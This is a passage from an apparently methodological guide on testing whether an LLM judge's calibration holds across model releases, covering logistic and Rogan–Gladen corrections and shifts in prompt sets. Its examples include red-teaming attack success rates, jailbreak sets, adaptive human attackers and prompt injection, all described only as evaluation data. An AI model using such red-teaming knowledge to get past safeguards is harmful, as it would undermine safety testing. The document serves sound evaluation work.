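The team doesn't have to estimate the noise in step 2, because the probability of a yes-or-no outcome determines its variance. To test only the slopes, the team should let the level of harm differ between releases in step 1.

The bootstrap can also reject a true null hypothesis far too often. Pötscher and Preinerstorfer (2025) show in *Valid Heteroskedasticity Robust Testing* that this can happen with every common correction. They compute critical values that hold under the worst possible pattern of noise, and their R package hrt implements the method. Most evaluators probably don't need this much protection, because the noise in yes-or-no outcomes can't follow an arbitrary pattern. But if a handful of high-scoring answers determines the slope, labelling more such answers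 will help more than changing the formula.

### The logistic version

*Logistic regression* keeps predictions between 0 and 1 by modelling the log of the odds, p/(1 − p), in place of the probability:

log[p/(1 − p)] = α + βS + γD + δ(S × D).

The model has the same terms as the linear model, but each additional point of score multiplies the odds of harm by a constant factor instead of adding a constant number of percentage points to its probability. It also implies the correct variance for a yes-or-no outcome, as long as the curve fits and the outputs are independent.

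To test whether the relation changed, the team fits the model with and without the two release terms. The *likelihood-ratio statistic* is twice the difference between the two fits' log-likelihoods, where the likelihood is the probability of the observed labels under the fitted model. In large samples, it has the same chi-square distribution as W. For the 400 labels, the statistic is 4.72 and the p-value is 0.09, close to the 0.11 from the robust Wald test.

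The tests of the interaction alone agree less well. The log-odds slopes are 0.27 for release A and 0.18 for release B, and the p-value for the difference is 0.26, compared with 0.10 in the linear model. This is because the null hypotheses differ. Two releases with different levels of harm can have equal slopes in log odds but unequal slopes in percentage points, or the reverse. A team that tests only the slope should decide beforehand which scale to use. The joint tests have nearly the same null hypothesis on both scales, that one relation describes both releases, so the choice matters less.

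### Very rare outcomes

Logistic regression can give infinite estimates and misleading Wald tests when almost no answers are harmful. Suppose experts find 6 harmful answers among 200 from release A and none among 200 from release B, and the model leaves out the scores. The estimated log odds for release B are minus infinity. Software typically reports a large negative number with an enormous standard error, so the Wald p-value is close to 1, whereas the likelihood-ratio test gives p = 0.004.

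Neither figure is reliable. If the releases were equally harmful, each of the six harmful answers would be about equally likely to come from either one, and the chance that all six came from the same release would be 0.03. This is the p-value from *Fisher's exact test*, which counts possible arrangements of the labels and doesn't need large samples.

An exact test can also take the scores into account. If the relation is the same in both releases, then among answers rated 9, the outcome doesn't depend on the release. The team can shuffle the release markers many times among answers with the same score, recompute its test statistic each time, and compare the actual value with the shuffled ones. This method doesn't assume that the relation follows a straight line or a logistic curve, but it tests whether the whole relation is unchanged and can't test the slope alone.

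To get an estimate as well as a p-value, the team can use *penalised* logistic regression. The most common version, Firth's method, adds a term to the likelihood that keeps the coefficients finite. In the example without scores, this is equivalent to adding half an answer to each of the four counts (harmful and harmless, for each release). The estimated odds of harm in release B are then about 0.075 times those in release A, but the margin of error is very wide because there are so few harmful answers.

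The number of harmful answers limits precision far more than the total number of labels does. A team can find more harmful answers by sending the experts a larger share of the high-scoring answers. Selecting by score doesn't bias the estimate of the relation, because the relation describes outcomes at a given score. However, the team must reweight the sample before estimating the overall share of harmful answers.

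### Allison's scaling problem

A difference between logistic coefficients is hard to interpret even with plenty of data. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, pointed out that these coefficients depend on the amount of unexplained variation in each group, so they can differ even if the underlying effects are equal.

To see why, suppose each answer has an underlying severity

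Y* = a + bS + σε,

where ε is random variation with a standard logistic distribution and σ sets its size. Experts call the answer harmful if Y* is above zero. Dividing by σ doesn't change whether Y* is above zero, so the probability of a harmful label depends only on a/σ and b/σ. Logistic regression estimates b/σ, not b. Doubling σ halves the coefficient, even though a point of score still adds the same amount of severity.

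For example, let release A's log odds be −3 + 0.5S. Release B's answers have the same underlying line, but they vary twice as much in ways the grader's rating doesn't reflect, perhaps because some contain working instructions and others only sound dangerous, so its log odds are −1.5 + 0.25S. With enough labels, a test of the interaction would find a changed slope, even though a point of score goes with the same increase in severity in both releases.

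Allison's example is the promotion of male and female biochemists. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Williams, 2024) reproduces the results, in which the coefficient on duration is 1.91 for men and 1.41 for women. The difference could mean that time counted for less in women's promotions, or that time counted equally but unmeasured factors varied about 36% more among women.

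Allison proposed a test that adjusts for unequal noise by assuming that at least one variable has the same underlying effect in both groups. If the model contains only a score and a release marker, that variable would have to be the score, but whether the score's effect has changed is the question being tested. Adding variables helps only if the team has good reason to believe that one of them has a stable effect. Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, argues that the method can have serious problems and shouldn't be used routinely. In simulations, Hoetker found that it improves on comparing coefficients directly but has significant limitations.

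The problem affects only claims about the underlying effect, such as "the rating reflects severity less well than it used to," not claims about the probability of harm at a given score. In the example above, that probability falls from 82% to 68% at a score of 9 and rises from 8% to 22% at a score of 1, so release A's calibration would give wrong predictions for release B whether b or σ had changed. Most evaluators use scores to predict outcomes, so they can usually avoid the problem by comparing probabilities instead of coefficients.

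### Comparing probabilities at fixed scores

As with the severity grades, the most useful result is the gap at the scores that affect decisions. A logistic model gives this gap too, as the difference between the two releases' predicted probabilities. For the 400 labels, with gaps in percentage points and 95% intervals in brackets, the results are:

| Score | Harmful in A | Harmful in B | Gap, linear model | Gap, logistic model |
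|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 100 | 5 of 50 | 0 (−10 to +10) | 0 (−9 to +9) |
| 5 | 15 of 50 | 11 of 50 | −8 (−17 to +1) | −6 (−16 to +3) |
| 9 | 25 of 50 | 34 of 100 | −16 (−31 to −1) | −17 (−33 to −2) |

The models give nearly the same estimates at every score, although their p-values for the interaction were 0.10 and 0.26. If the team had decided beforehand to focus on answers rated 9, it could report that the harmful share of those answers is probably lower in release B, by between 1 and 31 percentage points.

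This is still weak evidence. Comparing only the answers rated 9, without fitting a line or curve, gives the same gap of −16 points but an interval from −33 to +1. Fitting a line or curve narrows the interval by including answers with other scores, which helps only if the line or curve has roughly the right shape.

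## Outcome given score, or score given outcome: which relation should stay fixed

The tests so far compare how likely answers with the same score are to be harmful in each release. If the new release gives fewer harmful answers, that likelihood can change even when the grader works as well as before. A team that finds a break therefore needs to know whether the grader's errors changed or only the frequency of harm.

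### The same grader with less harm to find

Suppose the grader either flags an answer (S = 1) or doesn't (S = 0). Its *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of harmless answers that it leaves unflagged. Suppose also that Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.8 for both releases, but the *base rate*, the share of answers that are harmful, falls from 30% in release A to 5% in release B.

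Out of 1,000 answers from release A, 300 are harmful, and the grader flags 270 of them. It also flags 140 of the 700 harmless answers, so 270 of the 410 flagged answers are harmful, or 66%. Out of 1,000 answers from release B, it flags 45 of the 50 harmful ones and 190 of the 950 harmless ones. Now only 45 of 235 flagged answers are harmful, or 19%. This share is the *predictive value* of a flag. With θ for the base rate, the general formula is

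predictive value = θ × Se / [θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)].

If experts label 200 answers from each release and the labels match these rates, the interaction regression gives 0.05 + 0.61S for release A and 0.01 + 0.18S for release B. For flagged answers, the fitted rate is 47 percentage points lower in release B than in release A, with a standard error of about 8 points, so the test clearly rejects a stable relation.

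To test the error rates, the team can swap the roles of score and outcome:

S = a + bY + cD + d(Y × D) + error.

Here a is the share of harmless answers that the grader flags in release A, and a + b is the grader's sensitivity. Both releases have the line 0.2 + 0.7Y, so c and d are zero and the test finds no break.

That result is weaker than it looks because Release B's sample contains only 10 harmful answers. The grader flagged 9 of them, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 60% to 98%. When harm is rare, a test of error rates has little power to detect a fall in sensitivity, even with hundreds of labels.

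The two regressions also need different samples. A team can send experts extra high-scoring answers without biasing E[Y | S], but this does bias the error rates. If the experts label every flagged answer from release A but only a tenth of the unflagged ones, they see 270 of the harmful answers that the grader caught and only 3 of the 30 that it missed, so the grader's sensitivity appears to be 99%. Counting each labeled unflagged answer ten times corrects this bias.

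### Why both can't stay fixed

Now suppose the predictive values stay the same and the base rate falls. It can't fall to 5%, because slightly more than 5% of release A's unflagged answers are harmful, so the table uses 10%.

| | Harmful | Flagged | Harmful among flagged | Harmful among unflagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 30% | 41% | 66% | 5% | 90% | 80% |
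| B: same error rates | 5% | 23.5% | 19% | 0.7% | 90% | 80% |
| B: same predictive values | 10% | 8% | 66% | 5% | 53% | 97% |

In the last row, a flag means exactly what it meant before, but the grader misses almost half of the harmful answers.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that connects these quantities:

1 − Sp = [θ/(1 − θ)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × Se,

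where PPV is the predictive value of a flag. If θ changes and PPV doesn't, then Se or Sp has to change.

Chouldechova derived this to settle a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating had the same predictive value for both groups. Both findings were correct because the groups had different base rates, with 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffending and 39% of the white defendants. If predictive value and sensitivity are the same for both groups, the equation gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), crediting Kleinberg,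 Mullainathan and Raghavan, states that both sets of rates can match only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

Turning a 0-to-10 rating into a flag creates a related problem. Chouldechova points out that a score can have the same relation to the outcome in two groups while a flag based on it has different predictive values. In the running example, suppose the team flags answers rated 5 or more. In release A, 40% of the flagged answers are harmful. In the version of release B with higher scores and the same relation, 43% are, because more of the flagged answers have a 9. A change in a flag's predictive value therefore does not by itself show that the relation between rating and harm has changed.

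### Covariate shift and label shift

Machine learning researchers have names for these two patterns. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of scores changes but E[Y | S] doesn't. Under *label shift*, the base rate changes but the distributions of scores among harmful answers and among harmless answers don't. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, motivate label shift with medical diagnosis. Diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic changes how many people have the disease but not the symptoms it causes.

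Label shift is probably the better starting assumption when a developer trains a model to refuse more requests. Refusals replace some harmful answers, and if the remaining harmful answers resemble those from the old release, the grader should catch the same proportion. But the new release might instead make every answer slightly less harmful. A larger share of the remaining harmful answers would then be borderline, and the grader would miss a larger share of them.

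Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a disease as present when a continuous trait exceeds a fixed threshold. When the trait's average falls, the disease becomes rarer, sensitivity falls and specificity rises, with changes of up to 30% in each. So label shift is an assumption that needs checking even when the grader hasn't changed.

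The logistic model from the previous section helps with this check. The log odds of harm at a given score are

log[θ/(1 − θ)] + log[P(S | harmful)/P(S | harmless)].

Under label shift, only the left-hand term changes, and it changes by the same amount at every score. The coefficient γ on the release marker is therefore nonzero, while the interaction δ stays at zero. In the example with equal error rates, γ is −2.1 and δ is 0, although the slope in percentage points fell from 61 to 18. Under covariate shift, γ and δ are both zero. As long as the logistic curve fits, a nonzero δ rules out both kinds of shift, but a δ of zero doesn't distinguish between them.

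The choice of test depends on what the team will do with the result. If it sends flagged answers to human reviewers, it should test E[Y | S]. In the example with equal error rates, the reviewers used to find harm in two out of three flagged answers and now find it in one out of five, which matters to them whatever the cause. A team deciding whether to repair the grader should test the error rates, which in this example would show that the grader doesn't need repair. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for makers of medical tests, draws the same distinction. It recommends sensitivity and specificity for comparing devices evaluated in different populations, and says that patients and clinicians find predictive values most useful.

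A team can estimate the harmful share of a new release from its flags alone under either kind of shift, but it has to assume the right one. If the error rates stayed the same, applying release A's predictive values to release B gives an estimate of 0.235 × 0.66 + 0.765 × 0.05, or about 19%, when the true share is 5%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction and Youden's J

The alternative uses the error rates. The flagged share f consists of the harmful answers that the grader catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

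f = θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (f + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. For release B with the same error rates, it gives (0.235 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.05, which is correct.

The denominator is *Youden's J*, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measured difference between two models is J times the true difference when the grader has the same error rates on both. In the example J is 0.7, so a 25-percentage-point fall in the harm rate appears as a 17.5-point fall in the flag rate.

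For this reason they recommend choosing judges by J, or equivalently by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. In one of their cases, 8.3% of the test answers were violations. The first judge had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and the second had 0.57 and 0.92. The second judge has higher ordinary accuracy because most of the answers are harmless, but it misses more violations and has a lower J, 0.49 compared with 0.61.

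A small J makes the correction imprecise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance as

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/J²,

where n is the number of graded answers and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers with expert labels. Suppose the team grades 2,000 answers from release B and reuses release A's 200 labels, 140 harmless and 60 harmful. The estimate of 5% then has a standard error of 4.8 points, nearly all of it from the uncertain specificity. If the experts instead labelled 200 random answers from release B, the harmful share among them would have a standard error of only 1.5 points. The correction is attractive here only because the old labels cost nothing.

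Lee and colleagues compared the same options on Chatbot Arena votes, where the true outcome is which of two answers a user preferred. For all seven judges they tried, labeling the answers of interest directly was more precise than using the labels for calibration. The best judges came close to the point where the two options are equally precise, though, and on another benchmark the correction was more precise.

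The correction can also produce impossible values. For the version of release B with unchanged predictive values, only 8% of answers are flagged, and the formula gives −17%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs as similar or not, set negative estimates to zero. Its classifier had a specificity of 0.968, so an estimate was set to zero whenever the classifier marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. A clearly negative value is a useful warning, because a grader with the old specificity should flag more answers than were actually flagged, even if none are harmful.

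*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that raised no flags on one set of conversations. No correction can recover the true defect rate from that result, because a judge with low sensitivity might flag nothing whether defects are rare or common.

With more than two categories, a *confusion matrix* replaces sensitivity and specificity. It gives the probability of each grader label for each true label, and the team solves a system of linear equations for the true shares, as *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) sets out. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible recommendations and a judge that avoided extremes. The judge gave about 312 papers a "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced this to about 265. But the standard error rose from 2 to 12 papers, because a six-category matrix has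 many more entries to estimate.

### When a team can reuse a calibration

According to Lee and colleagues, a team can reuse error rates from one dataset on another if P(S | Y) is the same in both, even if the base rate differs. In their simulation, the true accuracy was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, while the methods that rely on a stable P(Y | S) did not. But the simulation held the error rates constant, so it doesn't show whether real judges have constant error rates.

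If the experts label a random sample of the new release, the sample's P(S | Y) and P(Y | S) both automatically match that release, so the choice between them affects only precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in this case estimators based on E[Y | S] are more precise than Rogan–Gladen. The argument for Rogan–Gladen therefore applies only when old labels are reused.

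Lee and colleagues justify their condition by noting that evaluators usually apply the same judge and prompt to both datasets. This justification is weak for model releases, because the judge reads the answer and not its true label. If release B writes longer answers and the judge makes more mistakes on long answers, the judge's error rates will change even though the judge itself has not. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style and prompt type can break the condition, and suggest estimating a separate confusion matrix for, say, short and long answers.

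Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite results from AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks with expert labels. One judge's sensitivity was 0.84 on the shortest third of attempts and 0.18 on the longest third. For two other judges, sensitivity fell from about 0.88 to 0.36 and 0.48. Ameur and colleagues took these figures from an earlier analysis that they did not rerun. Length may not be the cause, because long attempts may differ from short ones in other ways. But a team can't assume constant error rates when agents produce attempts of different lengths.

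They also derive the error that results from using release A's rates on release B in a large sample:

bias = [θ_B (Se_B − Se_A) + (1 − θ_B)(Sp_A − Sp_B)]/J_A.

When harm is rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. With 5% harmful answers and J = 0.7, a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 lowers the estimate by less than one percentage point. A fall in specificity from 0.80 to 0.75 raises the estimate by nearly 7 points, so the team would report about 12% harmful answers instead of 5%. Because most answers are harmless, the team can measure specificity fairly precisely with a modest number of new labels.

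Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't reliably help. If the judge is right more than half the time on one kind of answer and less than half the time on another, majority voting makes it more accurate on the first kind and less accurate on the second, which can widen the difference between releases. In simulations with four agents, partly based on real data, Ameur and colleagues found that a shared correction never recovered the agents' true ranking in 250 tries. In a separate simulation, having people label a random 12% of each agent's attempts kept the average error to about 2 percentage points.

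### A shared calibration that reversed a comparison

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested shared calibration on real answers. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. A judge model read each answer's reasoning, without the final letter, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true outcome. Fiedler estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity from Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then used them to correct both models' scores on the rest. A team with labels for an established model but none for a challenger would be in this position.

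In biology, Gemma was more accurate by 0.048, but the raw scores with Mistral Large as the judge put it behind by 0.127. When two models share a calibration, the specificity terms cancel from the difference, and the correction divides the raw gap by J. With Qwen's J of 0.382, the corrected gap was −0.330, which still had the wrong sign and was more than twice as large as the raw gap.

The table shows three subjects with Mistral Large as the judge. Gaps are Gemma minus Qwen, with 95% intervals in brackets.

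| | J, Gemma | J, Qwen | Difference in J | True gap | Gap with shared calibration | Gap with separate calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) | +0.048 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
| Maths | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.119 (−0.253 to +0.016) | +0.003 | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |
| Engineering | 0.342 | 0.446 | −0.104 (−0.245 to +0.038) | +0.012 | +0.208 (+0.122 to +0.319) | −0.073 (−0.291 to +0.122) |

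The biology result comes mostly from differences in the judge's sensitivity. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, since a model can pick the right letter after faulty reasoning, and Fiedler's method counts rejecting such an answer as a mistake. The judge would then be better than it looks, but the comparison of accuracy would still be wrong.

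Separate calibrations removed the false confidence in biology but gave an interval too wide to be useful, because the judge's accuracy on Gemma's answers was close to chance. PPI++, an estimator that uses each model's own labels, gave an estimate of the gap that had the right sign but was too large.

Conditions were better in maths, where J was moderate for both models and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared calibration still produced a gap of −0.089, with an interval that excluded the true value. Because the two models were almost equally accurate, a modest bias was enough to make one appear better. Fiedler concludes that an interval including zero is necessary for sharing a calibration but not sufficient.

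Fiedler recommends that evaluators report sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J, all with confidence intervals. They should also say whether the models shared a calibration and how many labels it used. If J is low or differs between models, they should weaken their claim instead of looking for the estimator with the most favourable result. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) adds that a larger calibration sample narrows the interval but doesn't make it safer to assume the calibration applies to the new data.

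Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B come from different developers and are not successive releases of one model. A judge's error rates may differ less between successive releases, but Fiedler did not test this.

### Equal accuracy and equal J are not enough

The difference in J can also miss a real problem, because J adds sensitivity and specificity together. In engineering, the judge's specificity was 0.16 lower for Gemma than for Qwen, with an interval that clearly excluded zero. The judge's sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma, which offset part of the difference, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. But the shared calibration overstated Gemma's lead by about 20 percentage points.

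*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a red-teaming example in which the judge's errors cause the entire expected difference between two systems' scores. Evaluators often compare systems by attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge labels successful. In the example, attacks on both systems truly succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured rates are 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other.

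These numbers imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 for the system that looks safer, and 0.90 and 0.70 for the other. J is 0.6 for both, so comparing J would show no difference. In the regression of score on outcome, the lines are 0.16 + 0.6Y and 0.30 + 0.6Y. The interaction d is zero, and c is 0.14, which equals the false difference between the systems. A team should therefore test c and d together, or compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

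Chouldechova and colleagues give several reasons to expect such differences in practice. They cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful behaviour, a mistake that was rare with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Apart from sampling noise, a judge that does better than guessing and has the same error rates on both models would rank them correctly. These two judges rank the models in opposite orders, so at least one of them probably has different error rates on the two models.

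Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a study that found measured success rates fall as models write longer outputs. Extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful answer harmless, so it is more likely that the judge's errors depend on length. Yet they find that jailbreaking studies seldom report how well their judge performs on each target model, and they recommend reporting it.

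## Prompt sets that differ between releases

So far, the two batches of prompts have differed only by chance. In practice, evaluators often change their prompts between releases, and the new mix of prompts alone can produce a break in the pooled regression.

If the two batches don't come from the same distribution, a team can still make a valid comparison by recording each prompt's type, including type in the statistical model, and testing whether the relation is the same within every type. This works only if prompts of the same type are comparable across the batches.

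With T for the type of prompt, the relation within one release is

E[Y | S = s] = Σ P(T = t | S = s) × E[Y | S = s, T = t], summing over all types t.

The overall relation between scores and outcomes can change between releases because the relation changed within some type of prompt, or because the mix of prompt types among answers with a given score changed.

### A false break and a hidden one

Suppose a suite contains requests for help with hacking and requests for violent fiction, and the grader either flags an answer or doesn't. Experts find 80% of the flagged hacking answers harmful, but only 20% of the flagged stories, because the grader flags violent scenes that the experts consider harmless. These rates are the same for both releases. In release A's sample, hacking makes up 75% of the flagged answers, so 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65% of flagged answers are harmful. Before testing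 release B, the team adds many fiction prompts. Hacking's share of the flagged answers falls to 25%, so only 35% of flagged answers are harmful.

With 200 flagged answers labelled per release, this fall of 30 percentage points has a standard error of 4.8 points, so the test strongly rejects a stable relation. Labelling more answers would shrink the standard error but not remove the false break, so the test would reject even more strongly.

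A change in the prompt mix can also hide a real break. In the second pair of rows below, the harmful share of flagged answers to hacking prompts halves, but the pooled figure stays at 35% because the new batch contains more hacking prompts.

| | Hacking's share of flagged answers | Harmful, hacking | Harmful, fiction | Harmful, all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False break: release A | 75% | 80% | 20% | 65% |
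| False break: release B | 25% | 80% | 20% | 35% |
| Hidden break: release A | 25% | 80% | 20% | 35% |
| Hidden break: release B | 75% | 40% | 20% | 35% |

Let G equal 1 for hacking prompts and 0 for fiction. The regression that handles both cases is

Y = a + bS + gG + h(S × G) + cD + d(S × D) + error.

The term S × G is necessary because a flag raises the probability of harm by different amounts for the two types. The test of c = d = 0 now compares answers to prompts of the same type. It can still miss changes that go in opposite directions for different types, because c and d average over them. This matters in practice because *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness rose in some categories of harm and fell in others. Testing every type separately requires two release coefficients per type, so a suite with eight types needs 16 coefficients and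 many more labels.

Published test suites contain types of prompt with very different predictive values. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that another team had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. Some were only requests for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. If a grader counts any helpful answer as a successful attack, experts will reject many of its flags on prompts like these. Adding more such prompts to a suite would then look like a change in the relation between scores and outcomes.

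Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend stating the *goal distribution*, the population of harmful requests that the prompts represent. An attack success rate estimates a probability over that population, and two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the probabilities they estimate.

Even identical prompts can produce different mixes of answers. If release B refuses most hacking requests, hacking's share of its flagged answers will fall. The fall from 65% to 35% is then a real effect of the release, and it matters to anyone who reviews flagged answers, but the relation within each type hasn't changed. In the study of Fable models, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% of a matched set of adversarial prompts and Fable 5 answered 56.1%. An automated search for attacks succeeded 8.75% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 5.02% against Fable 5. Among answered prompts, the rates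 were closer, at 12.1% and 9.7%, which suggests that much of the gap came from refusals. The two releases didn't answer the same prompts, however, so the remaining gap may partly reflect which ones they answered. For attacks based on persuasion, the gap persisted among answered prompts.

### Attackers who adapt to the model

When people attack a model in conversation, they choose each message in response to the previous answer, so two models receive different prompts from the second message onwards. An early example is the dataset of 38,961 attacks released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). In it, 324 crowdworkers attacked 12 models, which combined three sizes with four types, from a plain language model to one trained with human feedback. Each model received between 1,151 and 17,739 attacks, and about 50 workers made roughly 80% of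 the total.

Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random without telling them which model they had. This should make the workers' opening messages comparable across models, but not their later ones. To check for differences in how workers attacked, the team fitted a regression with indicators for model size and type, a separate intercept for each worker, and an automatic rating of how harmful the worker's plan was. The main results held, but workers wrote their plans before the conversations began, so the rating can't capture how they adapted.

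Another version of the analysis used an automatic harmlessness score to predict the workers' own ratings of success. It is close to the pooled regression because it includes markers for the models. As described, however, it has no interaction between score and model, so it can show whether models differ at a given score but not whether the slope differs between models.

The two measures also showed different patterns for the models trained with human feedback. The harmlessness score improved with model size, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend. A change in the relation could produce this difference, but noise in the ratings could too, because people who reviewed a sample of the attacks often disagreed about which had succeeded.

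Testing with live attackers can also lead to a different conclusion than testing with fixed prompts. Earlier work found that instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless reduced toxic output on fixed prompts. The same instruction made no clear difference when crowdworkers attacked the model. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than the crowdworkers' attacks.

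Attackers may also work harder against a more robust model. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset that trains models to prioritize the right instructions when instructions conflict, 127 people attacked GPT-5-Mini and a version hardened with the dataset. The success rate was 36.2% against the original and 11.7% against the hardened version, even though the attackers made more attempts per task against the hardened version, which makes the improvement more convincing. The hardened model's answers therefore probably come from more elaborate attacks, and a grader's errors may differ on those.

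### Prompts chosen because an older model failed

Developers often build difficult tests from the failures of their existing models. Suppose releases A and B each give harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 prompts, including 40 that both fail. If the developer keeps only the 100 prompts that A failed, A fails all of them and B fails 40, even though the releases are equally safe overall. Keeping only the prompts that B failed would reverse the result.

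This kind of selection also distorts the relation. If the team keeps prompts because experts found release A's answers harmful, all the stored answers from A are harmful whatever their scores, and A's line is flat at 100%. Collecting new answers from A reduces the distortion because some of the original failures were due to chance. But A will still tend to do worse on these prompts than on others.

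OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Attacker models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra on this set, and OpenAI says this is expected because of how it made the prompts. The gap therefore overstates the improvement that a neutral set would show. Astra also did better in a separate test with attackers that adapt to each model's answers, which is stronger evidence of improvement because those attackers could look for Astra's own weaknesses.

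For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) converts a score on selected prompts into an estimate for ordinary use. The bias test contains over 600 prompts that produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten. Using the same divisor for every release assumes that this ratio never changes. But the ratio is probably smaller for a newer model whose weaknesses differ from GPT-4o-mini's. Dividing by ten would then understate the newer model's bias in ordinary use.

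Selection doesn't explain every improvement on such prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by about 60% on conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models. The reduction was also about 60% on two sets that OpenAI chose by subject. If selection had caused most of the improvement, the reduction should have been clearly larger on the flagged conversations than on the other two sets.

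Filtering can also change how models rank. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used a series of "adversary" models to filter two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Filtering with stronger adversaries lowered every model's accuracy and greatly distorted the models' relative performance. This may be partly because the accuracies fell between 35% and 45%, close enough together for a few answers to change the ranking.

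Some teams select test cases separately for each model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested fixed prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, on 420 cases. To save money, it tested adaptive attacks on only 40 vulnerable cases, with a new selection for each target model. For Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of this increase may come from choosing vulnerable cases, and the adaptive results for different models come from different sets of cases.

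### Dropped and refreshed prompts

A test is *saturated* when nearly every model passes it. Dropping the easy prompts makes the remaining differences easier to see, but it also raises the base rate of harm. Suppose release A gives 50 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, and the grader flags 45 of them along with 95 of the 950 harmless answers. A flag then has a predictive value of 45/140, or 32%. Now suppose the team drops 900 prompts on which experts judged every release safe. If the grader flags 5 of the remaining 50 harmless answers, the predictive value is 45/50, or 90%. A team that used the full set for release A and the reduced set for release B would find a large break even if the releases gave identical answers.

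For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed examples from StrongReject, a jailbreak test, if all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe on them. If a team uses the grader to decide which answers are safe, the dropped prompts have no flagged answers, so removing them doesn't change the predictive value of a flag in the old data. But the remaining unflagged answers come from prompts that at least one model failed on, so they are probably harmful more often than the unflagged answers in the full set. The team also won't notice if a new release starts to fail on the dropped prompts.

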